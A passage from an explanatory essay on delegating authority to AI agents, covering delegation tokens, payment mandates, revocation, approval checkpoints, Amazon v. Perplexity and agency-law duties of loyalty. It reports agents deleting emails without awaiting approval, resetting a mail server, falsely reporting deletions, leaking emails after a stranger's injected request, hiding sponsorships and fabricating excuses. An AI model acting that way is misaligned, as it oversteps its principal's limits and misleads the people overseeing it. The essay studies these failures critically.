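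The references can be hashes, short codes computed from the other tokens. If somebody swapped in a different agent's token, the code would no longer match. Ruth's digital signature prevents the agent from giving itself broader authority, as long as the agent can't use her signing key. Before changing her booking, the airline checks the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together and compares the request with the limits. The agent's identifier will also help anyone who later wants to complain.

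The scheme has two drawbacks. Ruth may have to sign in separately for each service, as people do when they set up a new email program. The identity provider can also see which services her agent visits and build a detailed picture of her life. Another standard, W3C Verifiable Credentials, would let the agent disclose only the information each service needs, but it has less ready-made support for tasks such as revocation.

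Valid tokens prove that Ruth gave her agent authority, but not that she had that authority to give. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, starts from the principle that automated systems have no authority of their own and can only exercise what a principal holds or has received from somebody else. If Ruth had no right to give up Karl's seat, her agent had none either, even if its tokens were valid.

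### Turning a sentence into a rule

Ruth states her limits in ordinary sentences, but the airline's computers need formal rules. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* separates "task scoping", which covers what the agent may do, from "resource scoping", which covers the files, accounts and tools it may use. Plain language suits tasks because nobody can list in advance all the steps involved in rearranging a holiday. However, a language model may interpret a phrase such as "private emails" differently from one occasion to the next, whereas access-control software applies a formal rule the same way every time.

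The proposal therefore lets users state rules in ordinary language and uses conventional software to enforce them. In the paper's example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the permitted directories and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user reads the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. A malicious web page might still fool the agent, but the software would block its access to the financial folder.

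For the group trip, "move everyone and don't lose anybody's seat" could become a rule that permits changing the date for the whole booking and forbids removing a passenger. The rule could still fail if the model mistranslated the sentence and Ruth didn't notice, especially in a long policy. Even if the translation were accurate, the airline's system might file removing a passenger under "modify booking", which the rule allows. The paper leaves the reliability of such translations to future work and acknowledges that an attacker could target the translation. It also notes that the other side's system may have to enforce the rule, so Ruth depends on the airline to apply it.

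Some of these gaps matter less if the system has a sensible default. One option in the paper is to send the user any request that the policy neither allows nor forbids. This works much like a major-questions rule, because the policy's silence doesn't count as permission. Bucci and Lu similarly want a system to refuse any action it can't verify is authorised, even when a network failure prevents the check.

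### Signed purchases

A shop and a bank need less information than this, but they need it for each purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 and backed by more than 60 companies, records a purchase in signed documents that it also calls mandates. In that first version, a "cart mandate" covers purchases that the user approves on the spot. The merchant signs the exact items and price, which commits it to the offer, and then the user signs. An "intent mandate" covers purchases made while the user is away. It describes in words what the user wants, sets an expiry time, and can name acceptable merchants or require that the purchase be refundable. A separate "payment mandate" shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

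A cart mandate leaves much less to interpretation than a delegation token, because it specifies one transaction, including the exact price, while the token describes what an agent may do in general. A bank can use the cart mandate as evidence if Ruth later denies having bought the tickets. The intent mandate is looser, because somebody still has to judge whether a given hotel matches "somewhere quiet near the beach".

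Neither would have helped Karl much. A cart lists what Ruth is buying, not side effects of the purchase such as Karl's loss. A free cancellation might not involve a payment.

### When one agent passes the task to another

Ruth's agent might hand the hotel search to a specialist agent run by another company. The usual rule, which security engineers call attenuation, is that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority but never more. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires each delegation to narrow the permissions. The service at the end of the chain must validate every delegation back to the start, and it may refuse chains above a certain length.

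Attenuation limits the authority passed on at each link, but not necessarily the total. Suppose Ruth's agent asks three specialists to find rooms and gives each a limit of £250. Together they can't spend more than her £750. If it gives each of them £750, every link still obeys the rule, but they could spend £2,250 between them. Enforcing a limit on the total requires one running count that all the agents have to check.

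Limits can also be misunderstood when they pass between organisations. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that the receiving agent should reply with its own structured version of what it may do, such as "read-only access" to two columns of one dataset. The first agent or the user then approves this version, and the system logs it. This would reveal any misunderstanding before the work begins, provided somebody reads the reply.

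In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (August 2026) tested whether a limit still applies after a handover. An AI planning agent held a restricted document belonging to one organisation and could send it to a specialist inside or outside that organisation. Sending it outside earned a higher score but usually required approval. The main study ran four language models through 96 scenarios under six sets of rules, for a total of 2,304 runs, with 384 under each set.

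The agent broke the owner's restriction in 12% of runs when it had no rule about outside transfers, in 7% when it had a short written rule, and in none when it had a detailed one. When software enforced the restriction by checking the document's current permission label, 5.7% of runs ended in a violation. All of these happened in scenarios where a routine change to the document could make the label more permissive than the owner's original restriction. There were no violations when the software instead checked the original restriction and any genuine approvals since. This version blocked at least one forbidden attempt in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task properly.

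So a limit can survive a handover if the last check uses the principal's original grant, but checking against a copy of the limit may not be enough. The detailed written rule did equally well, but that result depends on the models complying with it. One model accounted for 18 of the 22 failures under the weaker software check. The experiment had three roles, but only the planning agent was a working AI model. The specialists made no decisions, so the study does not show what happens when several AI agents reinterpret a limit in turn.

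### Expiry and revocation

A mandate should end when the task does. Ruth's delegation token could expire on the day the group flies home, and she could revoke it earlier by going to the address it contains and marking it as withdrawn. If the agent used a stored login instead, she might have to change her password or sign out on every device to cut off its access, and she might not remember which agents still had access.

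Revocation works only if the system receiving the agent's instructions checks for it. Bucci and Lu warn that a system which checks authority only at the start of a session may keep accepting instructions after the authority has ended. If the airline checks every hour, an agent that acts in seconds has up to an hour to do what Ruth has just forbidden. Checking before every important action removes most of this delay, but Ruth may still revoke the authority just as a payment goes through. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable and want the rules to specify whether an action already under way may finish. The withdrawal also has to reach any specialists that received part of the task.

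These questions are more pressing when an agent has standing authority over money. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for customers. A trip ends, but an agent that moves savings between accounts every month could continue for years after its owner has lost a job or forgotten the instruction. Such an agent needs firm limits, an expiry date after which the owner must decide whether to renew its authority, and a way to revoke that authority without finding the original settings page.

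Revoking an agent's authority stops only its future actions. Even if Ruth had withdrawn all of her agent's permissions when Karl's email arrived, he would still have had no seat.

### Asking for approval during the task

Requiring an agent to ask permission before it acts can prevent such losses, but people who approve nearly every request will be tempted to stop reading them. Coding agents routinely ask before they change files or run commands, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless.

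Many users switch off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a reasonable way to supervise code that they can test and undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise the cancellation of a ticket, which may be hard to reverse.

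People also tend to overestimate how well they catch a machine's errors. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

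Expertise helps only up to a point. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, even the inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 45%. Ruth, approving a fare change on her phone, will probably do no better than these professionals did at a familiar job.

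Still, people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections but fewer than a quarter of those about malware. Firefox users, whose connection warnings had a different design, clicked past only a third of those warnings. The design of a request, and whether people expect it to matter, can greatly affect how they respond.

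The case for placing checkpoints carefully follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, d the chance that the person notices, L the loss that nobody can undo later, and c the cost of the interruption. A checkpoint is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > c

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Ruth would object to dropping Karl's seat, she would notice the problem at a checkpoint half the time, and his ticket cost £180. The checkpoint saves £9 on average, which is worth a minute of her time. With the same odds, a checkpoint before reserving a hotel with free cancellation saves 25p if a mistake would cause her £5 worth of bother, and a checkpoint before opening a search page saves nothing.

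The chance of noticing, d, also depends on how often the agent asks. If Ruth has approved thirty pointless requests that evening, she will pay less attention to the thirty-first. An unnecessary checkpoint therefore wastes time and lowers d at the other checkpoints. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* recommends automated rules for common situations and human approval for rare or sensitive ones.

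Checkpoints before irreversible steps need not be frequent. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. An action can be important even if it costs nothing, since a sent email or a disclosed medical record may be impossible to take back.

### Whose consent is needed

Even at a perfectly placed checkpoint, Ruth would be asked to approve the cancellation, although the ticket was Karl's. Airlines usually let whoever made a group booking manage it for everyone, which is convenient when the group only needs to choose seats. The same credentials that identify Ruth could support a stricter rule for cancellations, requiring a signature from Karl, or from an agent with his authority, before the airline removed him from the booking.

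This would give each traveller a veto over their own seat, and one friend who doesn't read messages could delay the whole group. If a change keeps everyone on the flight, notifying the travellers and giving them a day to object might be enough.

The company whose website the agent uses might also claim a say. An airline, for example, could insist that passengers make changes themselves. Amazon took a similar view of its shop and went to court over it.

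### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity released the web browser Comet in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and refusing to make its agents act transparently.

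Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon did not believe in customers' right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", Customer Experience Dive reported.

On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. On this view, a customer could not authorise an agent to use the account if the shop objected. The appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, civil liberties groups then filed a brief warning that Amazon's reading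 of the law would discourage journalism and research.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which the judges read as a person or a company. They concluded that the user accessed the site, with the Assistant's help, because the Assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

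An earlier case seemed to conflict with this conclusion. In 2016 the same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the company's users had agreed to share the promotion. The judges said the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon complained, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it.

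On 10 September the appeals court refused to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the court something that its own servers contradicted. The new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

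The August ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the judges said that different facts about Perplexity's control of the Assistant might change the answer. They left claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) undecided and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms may not help Amazon against Perplexity, however. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that the clauses on agents address Amazon's users, not companies like Perplexity. Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts but then reversed course.

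The ruling supports a user's choice to delegate, but on narrow grounds. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Ruth could give two agents the same instruction and receive the same parcel, yet only one provider might face a hacking claim, depending on where each agent's browser runs. Where the browser runs has little to do with whether Ruth had the right to send an agent, though the distinction may be a sound reading of an anti-hacking statute.

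### Should users have a right to delegate?

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue for a conditional right to delegate, which they define as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy do what the account holder could already do by hand. The user must be able to revoke this authority, and the agent must act as the user's representative and stay within the account's existing permissions. The right would not cover bulk data collection or bypassing security checks.

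Zhang and Xu's argument is mainly about investment. Users spend time setting up an agent, and its provider spends money making it work on a particular site. If the platform can then shut the agent out or demand a share of the gains, both will invest less. Economists call this a hold-up problem. But if the platform must admit every agent, providers will spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu therefore propose "certified delegation". If an agent met standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and data use, a platform could not refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still exclude agents that didn't meet the standards. Their simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate the effects on any real platform.

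Some of Amazon's reasons for refusing agents are better than others. In September, the day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Stolen passwords could hurt both customers and Amazon, so it is fair to demand evidence of this. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, because it is up to Ruth whether she sees what Amazon has picked out for her, and Amazon has an interest in steering her that she may not share.

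Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly apt, because a restaurant may get blamed for an app's wrong menu. But a delivery app lists the restaurant's food in its own app, whereas Comet uses the customer's existing account. Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant is closer, though few human assistants send pictures of the screen to their employer's servers, and none works for thousands of customers at once.

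Amazon has not always followed its own principle. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes an experimental Amazon tool that copied the listings of Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but does not offer it on Amazon, and bought the goods for Amazon's customers. Around Christmas, Burzio noticed a flurry of orders from odd email addresses, and she was glad of the sales until people began to complain. The episode suggests that Amazon sees the value of agents more readily when they are its own, though that doesn't make its objections to Comet wrong.

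The hardest disagreement is over whether agents must identify themselves. A shop needs to know when it is dealing with an agent to check the agent's mandate, and an agent that pretends to be a person defeats every safeguard built on credentials. But once Comet identifies itself, Amazon can block it, so Perplexity has a reason to hide that Comet is an agent. A duty to identify agents would be much easier to defend if platforms could not block identified agents without a good reason. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a good reason, and if the platform decides, the user's right to use an agent would give little protection.

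## Whose interests the agent serves

Suppose the hotel accepts Ruth's agent and checks its mandate. The agent books a £450 room, within her £750 limit, because the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission. A £200 room nearby would have suited her just as well. She is £250 worse off, even though the agent kept to every limit she set.

A human travel agent who secretly took that commission would have broken the law of agency. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, agents owe their principals loyalty, obedience, care and disclosure. Under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, so a court would be unlikely to find that Ruth's AI agent had itself breached any of these duties. The duties still describe well what people want from someone who acts for them, and what can go wrong.

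### The four duties

The duty of loyalty, as Kolt summarises it, forbids agents to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An AI agent has no bank account, so the profit would go to a company behind it. The hotel commission is one example, and another would be a provider using Ruth's emails to train a new model without asking her. She couldn't detect either breach from a booking confirmation. The provider's staff would know, and an outside tester might find out by making the same request many times, with and without a sponsored hotel among the options.

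An agent can also end up serving a stranger. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe a case documented by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which an AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. A human agent usually wants a bribe or some other advantage before betraying a client like this, but the AI agent did it in response to a message alone, because a language model processes its owner's instructions and everyone else's text together and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The owner could discover the breach from the agent's records, but only after the stranger had the emails.

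Principals can check obedience more easily, because they know what they asked for. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty* that an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. But the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A human agent who receives an unlawful instruction should refuse it and tell the principal.

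The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. Shapira and colleagues also documented an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email, which would breach any such standard. Ordinary carelessness is harder to judge. A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no profession whose norms a court could apply. Benchmarks rank models but don't establish what level of performance is adequate. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, suggest starting from the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Ruth's agent would then have to compare hotels at least as carefully as a competent travel agent.

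Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know, including conflicts of interest and breaches of the other duties. An AI agent can fail to do this without trying to deceive anyone. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Agents are also bad at predicting what they will cost to run. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that computing use on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, and that models underestimate their own use.

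A principal can check a bill afterwards, but an undisclosed conflict of interest is much harder to find because nothing prompts her to look. If the agent never mentions the commission, Ruth has no reason to question the choice of hotel.

### Rewards, supervision and punishment

Kolt argues that agency law identifies the right problems even though its usual remedies work poorly on software. Loyalty covers what instructions leave out, so a principal who can rely on it doesn't need to list prohibitions in every request.

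The usual remedies were designed for people. An employer can motivate a manager with a share of the profits, but this would work on an AI agent only if somebody built it to value money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, notes that building an agent to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives would not fix. For example, a customer-service agent may give the wrong refund policy in an unfamiliar case.

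AI agents work so fast that people struggle to supervise them, and an AI monitor may have the same faults as the agents it checks. Principals can punish human agents by dismissing them, suing them or ruining their reputations, but none of this deters software. Kolt warns that if an agent were designed to value its own freedom so that people could threaten it, it might resist being switched off.

These objections apply much less to the company that supplies the software than to the software itself. The company can pay fines and lose customers, and it can change how every copy of its agent behaves. Kolt relies on this in proposing liability for those who build, supply and use agents. Kolt also wants more "visibility", through identifiers for agents, records of their actions, continuous monitoring and better access for outside auditors.

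The rest of the proposal, which Kolt calls "inclusivity", is more contentious. Much alignment research is about how to make one AI system reliably pursue one person's goals. Kolt considers this too narrow, because an agent that faithfully ran its owner's online shop might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that do severe environmental damage. Kolt therefore argues that agents should promote a wider range of interests and values. There is a partial precedent in law, which can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

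But Kolt leaves open whose interests should count, and raises the possibility that agents should to some degree serve the commercial interests of the companies that paid to develop them. If Ruth's agent may weigh her savings against other people's interests, she can't tell whether it chose the £450 hotel for its solar panels or for the commission. It would be better if the agent worked for Ruth alone, within firm limits that protect everyone else. Lawyers work in roughly this way, since they argue for one side but may not lie to the court.

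### Can an agent with several masters be loyal?

Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI agent can be loyal even to its user. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent at each link in a chain. But several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, another that may host it, a developer that adds instructions and tools, and the user who types a request. The user can't see or change most of the others' choices. A hotel can bribe a human travel agent but can't directly change how that person reasons. An AI agent's provider shapes its reasoning from the start, and a hotel might alter that reasoning with instructions hidden on a web page.

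*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same argument, concludes that an agent cannot give one principal undivided loyalty unless somebody overrides its safeguards. Overriding them would create an "AI henchman" that obeyed its user even when the instructions were illegal or harmful.

This conclusion treats two very different kinds of rule alike. A rule that favours sponsored hotels makes an agent disloyal. A provider's rule against helping with fraud doesn't, because agency law never required anyone to commit fraud for a client. The provider could drop the first rule and keep the second. So having several companies behind an agent doesn't make disloyalty inevitable, but it gives each company an opportunity to make the agent disloyal and prevents the user from seeing whether any of them has done so.

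They may also be able to take it legally. The earlier paper points out that parties can change many of an agent's duties by contract, so a provider could use its terms of service to get Ruth's consent to commissions. The law limits this in some professions. California's Talent Agencies Act, for example, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split their fees with employers, and a contract can't waive those rules. Most work that AI agents do, such as managing email, has no equivalent rules.

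Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask how computer science can address each. Part of their answer is the application programming interface, or API, which defines the requests that one program will accept from another. An agent can send an airline's server any request, but the server controls which ones are carried out. Online shops already use such controls to verify purchases and deal with bots, so Desai and Riedl think fears of agents ordering a thousand pizzas are overblown.

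The other part is alignment training, which they concede is incomplete. Their earlier *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) found that computer science had neglected loyalty and the third parties who deal with agents. They now want developers to make loyalty and conflicts of interest part of alignment. They also want agents to explain their actions beforehand as well as afterwards, so that users can stop or correct them.

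Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for offering broad principles that give engineers little to implement. They also object that Kolt's account of agency law concentrates on harm to principals. Kolt does discuss harm to other people, but says little about the rules on when a third party, such as a hotel, can rely on what somebody's agent has promised.

The three accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. None would apply the law of human agents to software unchanged, and all accept that incentives designed for people don't work on software. Kolt is more pessimistic about monitoring than Desai and Riedl, who think software can be easier to monitor than a person, but he also notes that AI agents can record their own activities automatically. Such records make it fairly easy to find out what an agent did, but judging its loyalty often requires knowing why it did it, which is much harder to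 establish.

This is also why interfaces enforce authority better than loyalty. The hotel's server will accept a £450 booking as readily as a £200 one, and the airline's server accepted the cancellation of Karl's seat. Alignment could teach an agent to choose the £200 room, but the provider does the training and earns the commission. Desai and Riedl are probably right that engineers could build a much more loyal agent, which contradicts the claim that loyalty is impossible by construction, but somebody still has to give the provider a reason to want one.

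### Steered agents and outmatched agents

Experiments suggest that models will readily favour a sponsor. Cheong and colleagues report on a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) of how 23 language models recommend products. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes and users normally can't see. The models did this through omission and framing rather than explicit lies, so a user who checked every statement for accuracy might have found nothing wrong.

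An agent can also fail its principal without being paid to. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times that of better offers. If Ruth's agent behaved like this, hotels would gain more from replying faster than from improving their rooms.

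For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 to sell their own belongings and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each person then got an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which run would count. In the run that counted, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

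The stronger model got its users better terms:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed in the mixed markets | Opus users made about 2 more each |
| Price when selling the same item | Opus got $2.68 more on average |
| Price when buying the same item | Opus paid $2.45 less on average |
| One broken folding bike, same buyer and seller | $65 when Opus sold it, $38 when Haiku did |

The average item cost about $20, so the typical gain or loss was about an eighth of the price. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. Users therefore couldn't make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions.

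The people who did worse generally did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. These people had seen their results from all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers cannot do.

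The experiment was small, its participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market particularly competitive. Satisfaction may reflect more than price, since a person who wants an old bike out of the flat may be happy with $38. Still, the price differences are good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its user money, and the survey suggests that complaints won't reveal the loss.

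Haiku bargained for its users as well as it could, so its failure was one of competence, not loyalty. A company may sell a cheap agent just as a law firm may send a junior lawyer, but a client can usually tell that the lawyer is junior. Agency law's duty of disclosure suggests that a provider should at least warn users when their agent is likely to face a stronger one.

Anthropic also supplied the agents on both sides. A human agent needs the informed consent of both parties before representing them in the same deal. Kolt asks what should happen when two customers of one company negotiate through its agents. The question becomes harder if one customer pays more for a better model, because the company would then profit from selling one customer an advantage over the other.

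### A duty of loyalty for companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose to put the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no assets with which to pay a judgment. These companies would become fiduciaries, people or organisations that the law requires to put someone else's interests first. The common law probably won't do this by itself, because users don't control the companies in the way a principal controls an agent. The proposal therefore needs legislation. It contains four obligations:

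- **Disclosure:** companies would reveal referral fees, shared revenue and other commercial ties that could influence an agent's choices.
- **No harmful steering:** they would stop agents from favouring their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
- **Limits on data:** they would use what an agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
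- **Consent:** they would ask users before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users never see the options the agent rejected. Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, uses a customer's full shopping history to recommend products, but customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's interests against theirs. A customer who read a notice that Amazon has advertising partners still would not know whether a particular recommendation was a bad one.

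The proposal would protect Ruth fairly well against the effects of the hotel commission. The provider would have to disclose the commission and, more importantly, could not steer her to a room that cost £250 more for no benefit in order to earn it. Regulators would have to decide how much steering is "material", and small losses spread over millions of users should count. But the duties would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance, which already have fiduciary rules. They might not reach travel and shopping, where people already use agents, for years. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill from June 2026, would forbid agents to benefit their providers to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August.

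### What an agent should refuse to do

An agent that is perfectly loyal to its principal could be dangerous to other people. Agency law limits loyalty by requiring human agents to refuse unlawful instructions and to deal honestly with others. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a seller who wants a house with a crack described as well maintained. A human estate agent would refuse, if only for fear of losing a licence or being sued by the buyers. An AI agent without safeguards might write the false description. Training can make it refuse, but Cheong and colleagues note that people can get past such safeguards fairly cheaply.

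In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents to be loyal only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. A ruler who wants to arrest opponents illegally has so far had to rely on police officers, some of whom may refuse, but obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle.

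Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now read and reason about laws directly, and they would also impose legal duties on AI agents themselves. This seems to conflict with Genasci Smith and colleagues' point that nobody could enforce a duty on software, but the conflict is mostly about what the duty is for. Although a duty can't deter an agent, developers can use it to decide what to build, and courts can use it as a standard for judging the result.

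Developers would still have to decide which laws count and how sure an agent must be before it refuses. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whom Kolt cites, expect a better grasp of law to guide AI agents through most everyday situations, but not highly ambiguous ones that need a court. An agent that refused whenever it could find a conceivable legal objection would be useless. It would also be wrong to make agents enforce every law in a country whose laws are unjust, so developers have good reason to start with a short list of serious violations. In doubtful cases, an agent could do what the law expects of a human agent and explain to its principal why it has stopped.

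Agents need a similar line between withholding information and lying. Ruth's agent may keep her £750 limit secret from the hotel, since revealing it would weaken her position, but it should not invent a cheaper offer from a rival. Agents sometimes make things up without being told to. In Anthropic's market, one agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. That did no harm, but a similar fabrication could mislead a seller about something that mattered.

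A law-following agent might still have cancelled Karl's seat, because the airline's rules let Ruth do so. But agency law offers a less obvious reason to refuse. Ruth's friends had asked her to book for them, which arguably made her their agent and Karl one of her principals. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to pass the work to a subagent, and remains responsible for the subagent's actions. If Ruth owed Karl loyalty, she had no right to save money by giving up his seat. Her AI agent could have recognised this only by asking her how six people came to be on one booking.

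## Notice, records and reasons

Karl can't make any of these arguments until he knows what happened. He has only the airline's automatic email confirming that he no longer has a seat. For all he can tell, the airline overbooked the flight, Ruth dropped him on purpose, or somebody stole her password. To challenge the cancellation, he needs to know that an AI agent acted, which of its actions lost him the seat, who authorized it, why it acted, and whom to ask.

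### Notice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate or handle correspondence. Under the guidelines, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people should build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

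Even if EU law covered the group trip, Karl would probably have been told nothing. The duty applies to direct interaction with people, and the guidelines exclude background calls between AI systems with no human recipient, as well as simple automatic emails like the airline's. Ruth's agent never contacted Karl, so this rule would not have required it to notify him. If it had written to ask about his seat, it would have had to identify itself and name Ruth.

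*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), published three months before the guidelines, takes a broader view of transparency, extending it to everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. It acknowledges that companies would struggle to identify and notify all these people. An airline would have that difficulty with strangers who find a flight full, but it could have notified Karl, because it had his address and was already writing to him.

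Many providers had done little about disclosure before the duty took effect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of them. It did not test the products, so some of the 21 may have identified themselves anyway.

### The action path

Notice is only a start. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that an agent becomes more useful as its user watches it less, but that accountability then depends more on the software around the model, which controls permissions, keeps logs and stops actions. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". A product can have a log, an approval button and a complaints page and still fail someone like Karl, if the three don't connect to the same action. Shi and DiFranzo therefore follow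 one action through seven stages:

| Stage | Question | Karl's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and which people and things did the authority cover? | Ruth asked for a new date at little extra cost. She did not mention giving up seats. |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The agent's request to remove one passenger |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to its effect, and who can see it? | The agent and the airline may both have logs. Karl can see neither. |
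| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | Just before the cancellation, but the agent did not pause |
| Validation | What checked the action independently of the agent? | The airline accepted a valid instruction without checking whether Karl agreed. |
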